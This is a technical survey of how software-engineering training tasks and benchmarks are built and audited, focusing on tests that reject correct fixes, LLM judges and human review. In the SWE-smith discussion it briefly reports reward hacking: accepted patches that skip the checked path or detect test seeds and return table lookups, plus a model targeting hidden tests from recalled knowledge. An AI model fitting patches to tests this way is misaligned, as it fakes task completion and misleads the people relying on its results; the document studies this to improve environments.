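In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen team (2026) gives the judge access to the repository itself. It builds its training tasks with a pipeline called SWE-Universe, which turns issue-linked pull requests into tasks much as SWE-bench does. If the test script the pipeline writes fails the admission check, an agent keeps repairing the script until it passes. The team notes that passing the check doesn't ensure that the tests match the task statement.

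The quality judge is another agent, which works inside the task's environment. It can open files, run commands and read the tests, and typically takes between 20 and 40 turns per task. Several runs then vote on two questions:

- **Clarity:** could an engineer make a meaningful attempt from the statement and the repository?
- **Alignment:** do the tests match the statement, or are they stricter or more lenient?

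Human annotators had labelled a set of tasks on both questions, and their examples show why each question needs its own answer. One task statement consists of the words "do-while loop", but its tests also require the bitwise AND operator. A quick read is enough to see that this statement is unclear. Another task's statement is "Code to delete a dataset", and its test requires an output message that contains a typo. An agent that spells the message correctly gets no reward, and the only way to discover this is to read the test's expected output closely.

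The table shows how the Qwen team's judge compared with the human labels. Precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that match the human labels. Recall is the share of the humans' positive labels that the judge also marked positive. F1 combines the two into a score that is high only if both are high.

| Set-up | Clarity F1 | Alignment precision | Alignment recall | Alignment F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
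| Qwen-Plus, 3 votes | 94.67 | 74.00 | 78.72 | 76.29 |
| Qwen-Max, 5 votes | 93.24 | 72.73 | 85.11 | 78.43 |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes | 93.83 | 73.47 | 76.60 | 75.00 |
| The same, with examples | 92.31 | 78.72 | 78.72 | 78.72 |
| The same, with examples and gold patch | 90.78 | 75.93 | 87.23 | 81.19 |

Every set-up scores above 90 on clarity, while the best alignment score is 81.19. To judge clarity, the agent has to understand what the statement asks and whether the repository fills the gaps. Judging alignment also requires working out which behaviour the tests check, which can mean following a call through several files. The mismatch may be as small as the number 255 in place of the string '255'.

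Sample solutions improved the judge's alignment precision, and the gold patch improved its recall. The gold patch probably helps because it shows which names and values the developer introduced, so the judge can look for them in the statement. In SWE-rebench V2, adding the gold patch and tests made a judge worse at finding vague issues. These results are compatible because the gold patch is useful for judging the tests, but not for judging how clear the issue is to someone who hasn't seen the patch.

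The benchmark is small. The percentages are consistent with 47 positive alignment labels, of which the best judge found 41. On those counts, the last two rows differ by only four tasks. If "positive" means aligned, as the name of the label suggests, humans had marked 13 of the tasks this judge approved, about a quarter, as misaligned.

The label "misaligned" also covers both tests that accept wrong patches and tests that reject correct ones, so the F1 of 81.19 doesn't measure how well the judge finds false negatives alone. A builder who wants to find only false negatives needs the judge's more detailed answer, which indicates whether the tests are stricter or more lenient than the issue.

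The Qwen team describe the pool of tasks that survives the filter as still large, and report better results on two of three benchmarks after training on it. However, based on the benchmark figures and the same reading of "positive", the alignment question alone would discard about 13% of the tasks whose tests are fine. The judge also uses far more computing time per task than a model that reads three pieces of text once. It has a shell and could write a different fix and run the tests on it, but its instructions don't require this, so its verdict on whether a test is too strict may go unchecked.

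## Generating synthetic tasks whose tests accept other fixes

A builder can generate synthetic tasks instead of searching for pull requests with fair tests. The tests then don't have to be written after the issue. The builder can use tests that existed before the problem, write the problem statement after the tests, or restrict what new tests may call. Each approach prevents some false negatives but not others.

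### Breaking code that already works

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) starts from the current version of a project and inserts a bug. Existing tests that the bug breaks become the fail-to-pass tests, so nobody has to write new ones, and the gold patch undoes the bug. *SWE-smith* produced 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories, using five methods of inserting bugs.

| Method | How it makes the bug | Tasks | Median fail-to-pass tests |
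|---|---|---|---|
| LM Modify | A language model rewrites a function or class so that it contains a subtle bug | 17,887 | 4 |
| LM Rewrite | A model sees a function's name, parameters and description, but not its body, and implements it from scratch | 4,173 | 4 |
| Procedural | A script edits the code at random, for example by deleting a condition or changing a constant by one | 15,641 | 7 |
| Combine | A script merges several of these bugs from one file or module | 10,092 | 15 |
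| PR Mirror | A model undoes a real pull request in the current code | 2,344 | 3 |

In most of these tasks, the solver doesn't have to guess any names. The tests already ran on this project, so the functions they call existed, and the prompts for the first two methods tell the model not to change each function's name or parameters. The rest of the project also provides much more evidence of the correct behaviour than it would for a feature that nobody has built yet, since other functions call the broken one and the documentation often describes it.

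Some bugs do remove a name, though. One of the scripts deletes whole methods from a class and produced 1,180 tasks. Undoing a pull request can also delete a function that the pull request added, and the tests then call a function the solver can't see. Yang and colleagues tried this mirroring of pull requests on 100 SWE-bench tasks from Django. It recreated 92 of them, and 84 broke exactly the same tests as the original task. So a mirrored task usually has the same test requirements as the original.

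LM Rewrite prompts a model to write a working function, yet 35% of the rewrites broke at least one test. Many of these are presumably real mistakes, but others may be reasonable implementations that differ on a point the description doesn't settle. Yang and colleagues keep any rewrite that breaks a test, so some of the "bugs" may be correct patches that the tests reject. In those tasks, the agent has to guess the original author's choice to earn the reward.

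Avoiding mirrored pull requests may not reduce training value much. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 507 successful attempts from each kind of task except Combine, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 9.2% of the benchmark after training on mirrored pull requests, 8.8% after LM Rewrite, 8.6% after the procedural edits and 5.7% after LM Modify. The differences among the first three are within the margin of error. But planted bugs are small, with a median of five edited lines across the whole collection, so they give an agent little practice at building new features.

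### What the issue writer is shown

A planted bug has no issue, so a language model writes one. For each task, it receives:

- the code change that introduced the bug;
- the output of the failing tests;
- the source code of one fail-to-pass test, chosen at random;
- a real issue from SWE-bench Verified to imitate.

The prompt instructs the model to include code that reproduces the problem, but not to explain the cause or say which test failed. The model must also copy the sample issue's style, even if that issue is short or badly organised, so some of the resulting issues will be vague by design.

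The writer reads only one test, although the median task has six that must pass. Suppose a script deletes the condition that rejects negative timeouts, along with its error message, "timeout must be non-negative". One test checks that a negative timeout raises an error, and another checks the message. The writer sees only the first test and reports that the program accepts negative timeouts. A developer who restores the check with the message "timeout can't be negative" has fixed the reported problem but fails the second test. The writer could have found the original wording in the code change but had no particular reason to include it.

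The same can happen with a deleted constant, a sort order or a return value. When a task combines several bugs, the issue may also describe only some of them, much as a task statement may include only one of the three issues that a pull request closed.

These gaps matter less in SWE-smith as released because the fail-to-pass tests stay in the repository, where the agent can read and run them and find the missing wording. But the agent can also fit its patch to the tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined patches that had passed SWE-smith's tests and gone into a model's training data. One skipped the exact path that the test checked. Another detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table.

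Yang and colleagues suggest deleting the failing tests from the repository when using the tasks for evaluation. A builder might do the same for reinforcement learning to prevent such shortcuts. But any requirement missing from the issue can then cause a false negative. Yang and colleagues say they do not check their issues for underspecified text, so anyone who hides the tests should add that check.

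Another option is to include a failing test in the task statement. In an experiment on 600 mirrored pull requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 390 tasks when the statement was a failing test and its output, compared with about 320 when it was a model-written or original issue. But a small model trained on the solutions from the failing-test statements tried to reproduce the bug before fixing it in only 127 of 500 benchmark tasks, compared with 379 for the model trained with model-written issues.

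A written issue can also contradict the gold patch. Rajan found 15 cases in which an accepted SWE-smith patch followed the issue more closely than the gold patch did. These patches kept their reward because no test covered the behaviour on which the two patches differed. If a test had covered it, the patches that followed the issue would have failed. Such failures can't appear in Rajan's sample, which contains only patches that passed.

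### Writing the issue after the fix

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) builds 8,135 tasks from commits, the individual code changes recorded in a project's history, so the tasks don't depend on anyone having reported a problem.

1. Find Python projects with many commits, and pick out interesting changes using rules and a language model.
2. Work out how to build each version of the project, partly by hand.
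3. Run the commit's own tests on the code before and after the change to find the fail-to-pass tests. If the commit has no tests, generate some.
4. Have a language model write the task statement from the code change, the fail-to-pass tests and the results of running them.

Jain and colleagues call the last step back-translation. When given only the code change, the model often wrote generic statements that did not convey the purpose of the change. Giving it the tests as well made the statements more precise.

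This order helps with false negatives because the writer knows what the tests require. If a test imports a new function or checks for a particular message, the statement can name the function or quote the message. SWE-rebench V2's model-written statements, by contrast, can't give such names. But the writer may still leave out details that the tests check, and a statement that reads like a natural bug report has little room for a list of return values.

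R2E-Gym's tasks also leave the solver more freedom than SWE-smith's. Rajan ran accepted patches from both collections on the same inputs as the gold patches. In R2E-Gym, 59% of the accepted patches behaved differently only on inputs that the issue didn't describe, compared with 41% in SWE-smith. Rajan explains that a real feature has many valid implementations, whereas a small planted bug mostly just needs to be reversed. A test that checks one of those undescribed inputs could reject a good patch, and this could happen more often in R2E-Gym.

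Jain and colleagues also checked whether back-translated statements work as training data. A model trained on 400 successful attempts at tasks with real issues solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on 400 with synthetic issues solved 27.8%. This is good evidence that the synthetic tasks are useful, but it can't show whether their tests reject correct fixes, because both models were trained only on attempts that passed the tests.

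### Toxic tests

Jain and colleagues call generated tests "toxic" when they pass wrong patches and fail right ones. They use the term for tests that help choose the best of several patches, not for the tests that decide R2E-Gym's reward. They trained an agent to write ten tests for an issue. After setting aside patches that do worse on the project's existing tests, they rank the rest by how many of the ten each passes. To study this method, they ran the generated tests on a mix of right and wrong patches from 26 attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified.

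A toxic test is worse than one that is only too strict, because it favours the wrong patch. Suppose a right patch passes nine tests and fails the toxic one, while a wrong patch passes the toxic test and six others. The right patch still ranks higher, by nine to seven. But if the wrong patch has one subtle bug that only one test detects, both patches score nine and tie.

With an all-or-nothing reward, a correct patch gets no reward in both cases. Generated tests therefore need to meet a higher standard when a builder reuses them as a reward than when they are used for ranking. The admission check removes a toxic test only if the gold patch fails it.

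Any errors in SWE-bench Verified's own tests also carry over into toxicity measurements made on it. If the benchmark wrongly rejected a correct patch, a generated test that accepted the patch would appear to have accepted a bad one.

### Rules for agents that write tests

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, try to keep an agent from writing over-specified tests. Their collection, Scale-SWE, has 100,000 tasks from 5,200 Python repositories. One agent sets up the project, a second writes tests where the pull request has no usable ones, and a third writes the task statement.

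The test-writing agent sees the pull request and can run code. Its instructions are to:

- write between two and ten test functions;
- never call a new function directly, but call the public function that uses it;
- run the tests on the fixed code, where all of them must pass;
- run them on the original code, where all of them must fail, and rewrite any that crash with an import error.

In the pylint task, these rules would require the agent to rewrite a test file that imports `get_annotation`. The new test could generate a class diagram and look for the type hint in the output. It would then accept a patch that puts the logic somewhere else, although it might still reject one that writes the type differently.

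The rules don't cover every new name. A test may call an existing function with a new parameter, like Django's `edit_only`, which causes a different error from a failed import. The same prompt even suggests checking for new keys in a program's output, with `check_result` as its example. If the task statement doesn't give the key, a solver is no more likely to guess it than a function name. The rule is also hard to follow when the whole feature is a new public function, because no existing function calls it.

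The rules also don't specify where expected values should come from. If a test fails on the fixed code, the agent has to rewrite the test, so the gold patch's behaviour becomes the standard even where another result would be just as good.

The rules apply only to tests that the agent writes. If the pull request already has fail-to-pass tests, Zhao and colleagues use those, including any that call private helpers. Each task stores the developer's tests in `f2p_patch` and the agent's in `f2p_script`, so a builder can screen the developer's tests more strictly.

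### Writing the statement from the tests

Scale-SWE's third agent writes the problem statement and is supposed to close the remaining gaps. It receives the pull request and the tests, and Zhao and colleagues say its statement must specify any new interfaces that the tests require. They chose Gemini 3 Pro for this step because its statements were more consistent and revealed less of the solution.

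The published prompt only partly supports that aim. It forbids mentioning file paths and internal function names unless the pull request's description already does. If a developer's test calls a new private helper that the description doesn't name, the model can't tell the solver what the test needs without breaking this rule. The final checklist includes a check for whether the statement gives away the solution, but not for whether it covers everything the tests check. When the description is vague, the prompt also tells the model to "hallucinate" a likely error message from the code change, which could mislead a solver if the guess is wrong.

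Four senior PhD students then checked 100 random tasks and judged 94 of them valid, with a working environment, sound tests and a sound problem statement. That is encouraging, but the paper doesn't describe running any alternative patches, and over-specified tests are hard to spot by reading alone. Liu and colleagues later included both Scale-SWE and R2E-Gym in their execution audit, which looked for tests that reject valid fixes.

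If a statement mentions everything its tests check, the tests can't reject a patch for missing an unstated detail, but they may still accept wrong patches. For example, a statement might describe a function that sorts names, ignoring case, while the only test checks that the list "b", "A" becomes "A", "b". The statement covers everything the test checks, so any correct patch will pass, but so will a function that just reverses the list.

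Tests often accept wrong patches. Liu and colleagues examined 17,861 tasks from R2E-Gym, Scale-SWE and SWE-rebench V2 that had passed an admission check. In 5,351 of them (30%), a plausible but wrong patch written from the issue alone received full reward. Adding tests is the obvious remedy, but it can create new false negatives.

### False negatives from added tests

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, generated extra tests for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in order to catch wrong patches. They knew that such tests might copy the gold patch's choices and took several precautions:

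- The first prompt tells the model to test behaviour and not the exact form of the gold patch's output.
- A second prompt has the model look for exact error messages, unnecessary ordering and other ties to the gold patch, and loosen them.
- Later, a model writes variations of the gold patch. If three models judge by majority vote that a variation is equivalent to the gold patch, but the new tests reject it, another model loosens the tests.

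Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 with added tests tied to the gold patch's behaviour. They revised or removed those checks before reporting their results.

The design suggests two reasons why the precautions missed these tests. First, after the loosening step, the pipeline has more tests written to cover lines related to the gold patch that the existing tests don't run, which pulls the new tests back towards that implementation. Second, the prompt for the variations specifies subtly wrong patches, so an equivalent patch appears only by accident. Even an equivalent patch starts from the gold patch and will probably keep the same names and messages, in which case it can't reveal a test that requires them.

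Yu and colleagues call the 53 tasks a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but that is a share of tasks, not of correct patches. The new tests reject 1,683 patches that the original tests had accepted if the 53 tasks are left out, and 2,184 if they are included with corrected tests. These tasks, about a tenth of the total, therefore account for 23% of the rejected patches. Their original tests may have been especially weak, or some of the corrected tests may still be too strict.

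It can be hard to tell whether an added test is fair, as one of Yu and colleagues' examples shows. The issue in django-10973 is a request for Django's PostgreSQL client to pass the password through an environment variable. The gold patch converts the password to a string first. An added test uses passwords that aren't strings, and Yu and colleagues count the 25 previously accepted patches that fail it as wrong. But their summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so the test is fair only if something in the repository shows that Django should support them.

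### Generated tests that fail on the gold patch

A generated test can also be broken, so that it rejects even the gold patch, the task's reference fix. In the audit, which first appeared in June 2026, Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests for 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with each test meant to block a particular wrong patch. Rajan then ran 111 of the tests on the gold patch. Six gave no usable result, and 65 of the other 105 (61.9%) failed.

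Rajan examined six failing tests and found an ordinary bug in each, such as a wrong import path, a repeated argument or a check that expected the opposite of the function's documented behaviour. No patch can pass a test with a wrong import path, so adding that test to the reward would make the task impossible.

Reading the tests was a poor way to find these errors. In a run without the gold-patch check, a language-model judge approved 24 tests as blocking their target patch. Running them gave a clear result for 19, of which 14 failed on the gold patch. The sample is small and the test writer is an older model, so 61.9% shouldn't be taken as a current failure rate. The remedy is to run every new test on the gold patch and discard those that fail, which takes little compute with any model. An error or a skipped test should count as a failure.

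Generated tests can be useful with that check in place. In a November extension of the audit, Rajan obtained tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in SWE-smith's training data, each of which passes on the gold patch and fails on its wrong patch. But because this compares only two patches, a test can still reject other correct patches by checking something they do differently from the gold patch.

Rajan's comparison of accepted SWE-smith patches suggests how often this could happen. Of the 873 patches, 530 behaved differently from the gold patch on at least one input, and 169 did so on inputs that the issue describes. A model reviewer judged 60 of those 169 patches wrong, 91 harmlessly different (in ordering or formatting, for example), and 18 unclear.

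If a test writer ran the gold patch on those same inputs and used its output as the expected answer, the tests would catch the 60 wrong patches but also reject the 91 harmless ones. The exact split is uncertain, because a second model judged 88 patches wrong and no human reviewed them. Wu and colleagues give similar reasons why valid patches can differ from a reference: more than one output may be permissible, the internal structure may differ, or the requirement may not specify how to handle an input. A generated test's expected value therefore needs support from the task statement or the repository, not just from the gold patch's output.

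The table compares these approaches with ordinary pull-request tasks.

| Tasks | Source of the code change | Source of the tests | Source of the statement | Remaining risk of false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull-request tasks such as SWE-Gym | Merged pull request | The same pull request | Issue written before the fix | Any detail that the developer chose later |
| SWE-smith, planted bugs | Script or language model | Existing tests | Model that sees the bug, the test output and one failing test | Deleted messages, values and sometimes methods, if the builder hides the tests |
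| SWE-smith, mirrored pull requests | Model that undoes a pull request | Existing tests | The same as for planted bugs | The same, plus new names from the original pull request |
| R2E-Gym | Commit | The commit's tests, or generated ones | Model that sees the change and the tests | Details the writer leaves out, and gold-patch behaviour copied into generated tests |
| Scale-SWE | Merged pull request | Developer's tests, or an agent's if there are none | Model that sees the pull request and the tests | Private helpers in developers' tests; new keys, parameters and exact values in agents' tests |
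| SWE-bench Verified with SWE-ABS tests | Merged pull request | Original tests plus generated ones | Original issue | Everything in the original tests, plus new checks tied to the gold patch |

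## Reviewing tasks with human engineers

Some over-specified tests get through however a builder obtains tasks. One way to find them is to have experienced engineers read every task. OpenAI organised three large reviews of this kind for benchmarks, one in 2024 and two in 2026. A builder could follow the same procedure for a training set.

### The 2024 screening

OpenAI had 93 software developers who knew Python review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench. Its own engineers first labelled 50 tasks very carefully and used them as an entrance test for the developers. The developers didn't need to know the projects beforehand, but they had time to study each codebase.

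OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* set out the steps for each task:

1. Open the pull request and get to know the relevant code.
2. Read the issue text, without following links or reading the discussion below it. Rate from 0 to 3 how well it specifies the task.
3. Read the gold patch and the test changes. Rate from 0 to 3 whether all reasonable solutions would pass the tests.
4. Estimate how long the fix would take, and report any other serious problem.
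5. Rate your confidence in these answers from 1 to 5.

Each of the two severity ratings needs a written explanation of at least 100 characters. The question about tests appears under the heading "False Negatives" and has this scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The tests accept every possible solution |
| 1 | The tests accept most correct solutions but may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | The tests may miss some perfectly reasonable solutions |
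| 3 | The tests are too narrow or too broad, or look for something other than what the issue is about |

The example for a 3 is scikit-learn-14520, the task about the ignored `copy` setting.

A builder who reuses these instructions might change three things. Annotators open the pull request before they rate the issue, which may bias them as it can bias a model judge. A rating of 3 covers both tests that are too narrow and tests that are too broad, so only the written explanation shows which problem the annotator found. Under the instructions, tests also shouldn't rely on any detail missing from the issue, which, taken literally, would count against a test whose requirement is obvious from the surrounding code.

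### Combining three opinions

Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI used the most severe of their ratings. It dropped a task if even one developer rated the statement or the tests 2 or 3, or reported another major problem.

Suppose, for example, that each reviewer notices 60% of unfair tests and wrongly objects to 10% of fair ones, and that the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

| Rule for dropping a task | Unfair tests caught | Fair tests dropped |
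|---|---|---|
| One reviewer objects, with no others | 60% | 10% |
| At least two of three object | 65% | 3% |
| Any of three objects | 94% | 27% |

The last rule suits someone who has many more tasks than they need. In practice it will catch fewer than 94%, because a flaw that one reviewer misses is often hard for the others to see.

At least one annotator objected to the tests in 61.1% of tasks and to the problem statement in 38.3%. In total, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 539. OpenAI kept as many as possible of those that would take more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500. The best score for its GPT-4o model rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

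The 61.1% is not the share of tasks with unfair tests. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the annotators agreed and found a Krippendorff's α of 0.41 for their ratings of tests. An α of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67.

Together, the two figures show roughly how often the three annotators were split. The definition is α = 1 − D/E, where D is the share of annotator pairs who disagree and E is the share expected by chance. If m is the share of tasks on which the annotators were split, then D = 2m/3, because two of the three pairs disagree in every split. If p is the share of all ratings that were objections, then E = 2p(1 − p). Since α is 0.41 and 61.1% of tasks drew at least one objection, m must be between about 40% and 44%. So in roughly two-thirds of the tasks with an objection,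 at least one annotator found the tests acceptable. The objectors may still have been right, since one careful reader can notice an import that two others missed.

### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 the best models solved about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

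They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- 35.5% had narrow tests, which demand unstated details (49 tasks).
- 18.8% had wide tests, which go beyond the description (26 tasks).
- 5.1% had other problems (7 tasks).

That makes 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. Narrow and wide tests alone account for 75 tasks, or 15%. If the engineers' verdicts are right, 16% is the minimum for the whole benchmark, because the engineers didn't audit the other 362 tasks. Some of those may have tests that accept o3's usual solution but reject others that are just as good. Aggarwal and Hu's two language models, which judged all 500 tasks, agreed that 23% were over-specified.

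The summary of Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview with OpenAI's Mia Glaese and Olivia Watkins, describes more than 60% of the "remaining problems" as unsolvable. Those tasks were chosen because a strong model had trouble with them, so a builder shouldn't apply that figure to a whole collection. The 16% would be too low, because it comes from a set that people had already screened. In the unscreened SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang and colleagues found a test that rejects correct fixes 55% of the time.

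All 82 flawed tasks had passed the 2024 screening, so none of the three annotators for each task had given its tests a 2 or a 3. One of these tasks was pylint-4551, whose tests import a function by a name introduced in the gold patch. The annotators' instructions included a specific warning about new function names.

Glaese told Latent Space that the task was hard enough to need three reviews, and that perhaps there should have been more. Watkins pointed out that flaws are much easier to find by examining a capable agent's best attempt at a task than by reading the task alone. She believed that the 2026 reviewers could see such attempts. In 2024 an annotator had to imagine the other ways someone might fix the bug, whereas a reviewer with a failed patch only has to decide whether that patch is wrong.

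### Solutions recalled from training

Reviewing only the tasks that a model fails can miss unfair tests if the model already knows what those tests require. OpenAI noticed this problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 almost impossible tasks.

One was django-14725, where the model recalled the `edit_only` parameter, which the task did not state. Its written reasoning showed knowledge of Django's release notes. There, the model noted that the repository might predate the parameter, but decided to implement it because hidden tests would check the new behaviour. A builder who treated every test GPT-5.2 could pass as valid would have wrongly accepted this one.

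To see how common such knowledge was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, reproduced a comment in an Astropy file word for word.

Training tasks come from public repositories, so a recent model may have seen the fix during training, and its success is weak evidence that a test is fair. Success is better evidence if the model's training data ends before the fix was public. A builder can also search successful attempts for names that appear in neither the task statement nor the original code, since the model may have remembered them.

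### The July 2026 audit

In February, OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of larger tasks from more varied projects. Its builders had taken more care with the task statements. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes how human experts write a statement, a list of requirements and, optionally, a description of the interface for each task. People also check the tests for relevance and random failures. These steps address several common causes of false negatives, so the benchmark is a useful test of how well careful preparation can prevent them.

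OpenAI audited its 731 public tasks in July. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks:

- **Agent-assisted review:** agents investigated each task several times inside its repository, where they could run the tests and study failed attempts. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision.
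- **Engineers' review:** five trained engineers judged each task from the statement, tests and gold patch. Only then could they consult the filter's analysis or a model's attempt. Disagreements and uncertain cases went to further review.

The agent-assisted review classified 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken, and the engineers classified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

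One of the broken tasks comes from the OpenLibrary project. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, its description calls for a single space but the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly gets no credit.

"Broken" also includes tests that are too weak and let incomplete fixes pass, which is the opposite problem. The engineers gave this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Subtracting those tasks gives a better idea of how many might reject a correct patch:

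| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Mainly because the tests are too weak | about 30 | about 69 |
| Mainly for other reasons | about 170 (23%) | about 180 (25%) |

Most of the difference between the two reviews therefore comes from weak tests. The totals for problems that can cause false negatives nearly match, although the reviewers sometimes put the same task in different categories. Some tasks had several problems, so the counts are approximate. Even so, nearly a quarter of the tasks seem to have a mismatch that could make the tests reject a correct patch, despite the human-written requirements. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

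OpenAI released all of its 2024 annotations, which allowed Badertdinov and colleagues to train a classifier on them. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) objects that the 2026 withdrawals came without an audit trail, since OpenAI published its findings but not the label for each task. Outsiders therefore can't check individual labels or use them to test a new screening method.

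### Why some estimates are lower

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025), who work with Epoch AI, estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are invalid. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions on the benchmark's leaderboard had solved, checked 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If the same rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. Applying that rate also to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved gives the upper figure of 10%.

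Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict in order to find an upper limit. In one task, the issue reports a problem with negative hours, but the hidden test also checks negative minutes. They counted this task as invalid, although many developers would expect a good fix to cover minutes too.

Brand and Denain's 6% is lower than OpenAI's 16% mostly because OpenAI looked at a larger group of difficult tasks and its reviewers found flaws in a larger share of them. The middle row below is hypothetical and combines Brand and Denain's group of tasks with OpenAI's flaw rate.

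| Difficult tasks | Share judged invalid | Invalid tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 35% | 30 | 6% |
| 85 | 59.4% | 50 | 10% |
| 138 | 59.4% | 82 | 16% |

The 35% is uncertain because it comes from only 40 tasks, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each task, which gave more chances to notice a flaw. Brand and Denain also argue that maintainers had vetted every task by merging its fix. That is a good reason to trust the gold patch, but the maintainers weren't judging whether the tests would accept other fixes. *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's page of current results, still gives the 5–10% estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

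Other researchers went further and assumed that SWE-bench Verified has no false negatives. In an experiment published in March 2026, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest decided whether they would merge patches written by agents. The researchers treated any patch that failed the hidden tests as one the maintainers would also have rejected. They gave two reasons for this. People had already screened the benchmark for unfair tests, and when maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, from 27 tasks, they found a valid patch in only one task (3.7%).

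The assumption was reasonable for their purpose. They mainly wanted to know how many accepted patches were good enough to merge, and correcting for the 3.7% barely changed their results. But it doesn't show that the tests are fair enough to use as a reward:

- The sample is small and wasn't random. Even a random sample with one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.
- Maintainers also reject patches for poor style. When they reviewed gold patches without being told what they were, they accepted only 68%. A correct but untidy patch could therefore be a false negative for training without counting as one here.
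- The check covers only patches that particular agents happened to write.

### What a training-set builder can copy

Some parts of these reviews are easy to adopt. A builder can give reviewers an entrance test based on carefully labelled tasks, require written reasons, and show them failed attempts, which reinforcement learning produces in large numbers, after they have formed their own view. The builder can also ask each reviewer who objects to a task for a specific correct fix that the task's tests would reject, because colleagues can check that more easily than a numerical rating.

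Reviewing tasks by hand takes a lot of work. Oliva and colleagues tried OpenAI's procedure on 840 SWE-Gym tasks. Their seven reviewers, all software-engineering researchers with at least three years of professional experience, spent a week studying OpenAI's published labels before they began. Two of them then rated each task, which usually took 20 to 40 minutes per person, plus up to two hours to get used to each new project. The work took seven weeks and about 882 person-hours, and all the reviewers reported significant burnout.

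Their weekly agreement never reached 0.67. For the test ratings, it ranged from slightly below zero, which is no better than chance, to 0.39. It was highest in the first week, when many tasks came from pydantic, a project they had already discussed in depth, and lowest for SQLGlot, which they knew less well. They concluded that large-scale review needs developers who actively work on each project. That is hard to arrange for SWE-rebench, whose first version covers 3,468 repositories. At two hours per repository, one reviewer would need almost 7,000 hours just to get used to them.

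Oliva and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's 2024 screening took about 2,265 hours, or roughly 27 minutes per rating, and that such work costs around $100,000 per 1,000 tasks. At those rates, a builder who wanted 1,000 tasks and discarded the same share as OpenAI did would have to review about 3,150, which would take about 4,200 hours and cost about $315,000. Reviewing 30,000 tasks, slightly fewer than SWE-rebench V2 takes from linked issues, would take 40,000 hours and cost $3 million.

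Most builders can therefore have people review only part of a collection. They could concentrate on tasks that a strong model rarely solves or that an automatic filter flags, as OpenAI did in its 2026 audits. This finds many flaws per hour of work, but estimating how common they are overall requires a random sample. Three reviewers could rate 200 random tasks in about 270 hours. That sample would be large enough to estimate the share of tasks with unfair tests to within about seven percentage points, not counting the reviewers' own errors. The builder could also use the labels to calibrate an automatic filter for the remaining tasks, as Badertdinov and colleagues did with OpenAI's labels.

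## Screening tasks with language-model judges

A language model can read one task's statement and tests for a few cents, so a builder can screen a whole collection this way. Aggarwal and Hu's screen, published in November 2026, checks only for over-specified tests, so its error rates are the most useful for this problem.

### The question and the scale

The judge decides whether the fail-to-pass tests are fair, meaning that every reasonable fix by a competent developer would pass them, and gives a score from 1 to 4.

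| Score | What the tests check | Example from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1, directly specified | The behaviour that the statement describes | `q.clear()` leaves items in a queue, and the test checks that the queue is empty afterwards |
| 2, reasonably specified | Also things that a careful reader would infer | A rounding bug, tested on a related number as well |
| 3, mildly over-specified | Visible behaviour, but only one of several valid choices | The issue asks for a clear error, and the test requires one exact message |
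| 4, significantly over-specified | How the developer wrote the fix | Saving a user with an emoji in their name crashes, and the test calls a private function and expects "?" |

Scores of 1 and 2 mean that the task is fine. The difference between 3 and 4 matters mainly for repair.

Before scoring, the model follows much the same steps as the earlier checklist for reading one test file. It then bases the score on the worst requirement it finds. If it can describe a reasonable fix that would fail, it must give a 3 or 4. It also returns the lines of the test that would cause the failure, which a person can check quickly.

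### What the judges see

Each judge gets the task statement, the test changes and the names of the fail-to-pass tests. For SWE-Bench Pro, it also gets the list of requirements and the interface description, because agents receive those too.

The judges do not receive the gold patch, because Aggarwal and Hu want them to reason from what an agent would know, and a model that has seen one correct fix may treat that fix as the standard. They do not receive the repository either, which limits the work to one model call per judge. They also ignore pass-to-pass tests, so an environment builder needs another way to find old tests that contradict the fix.

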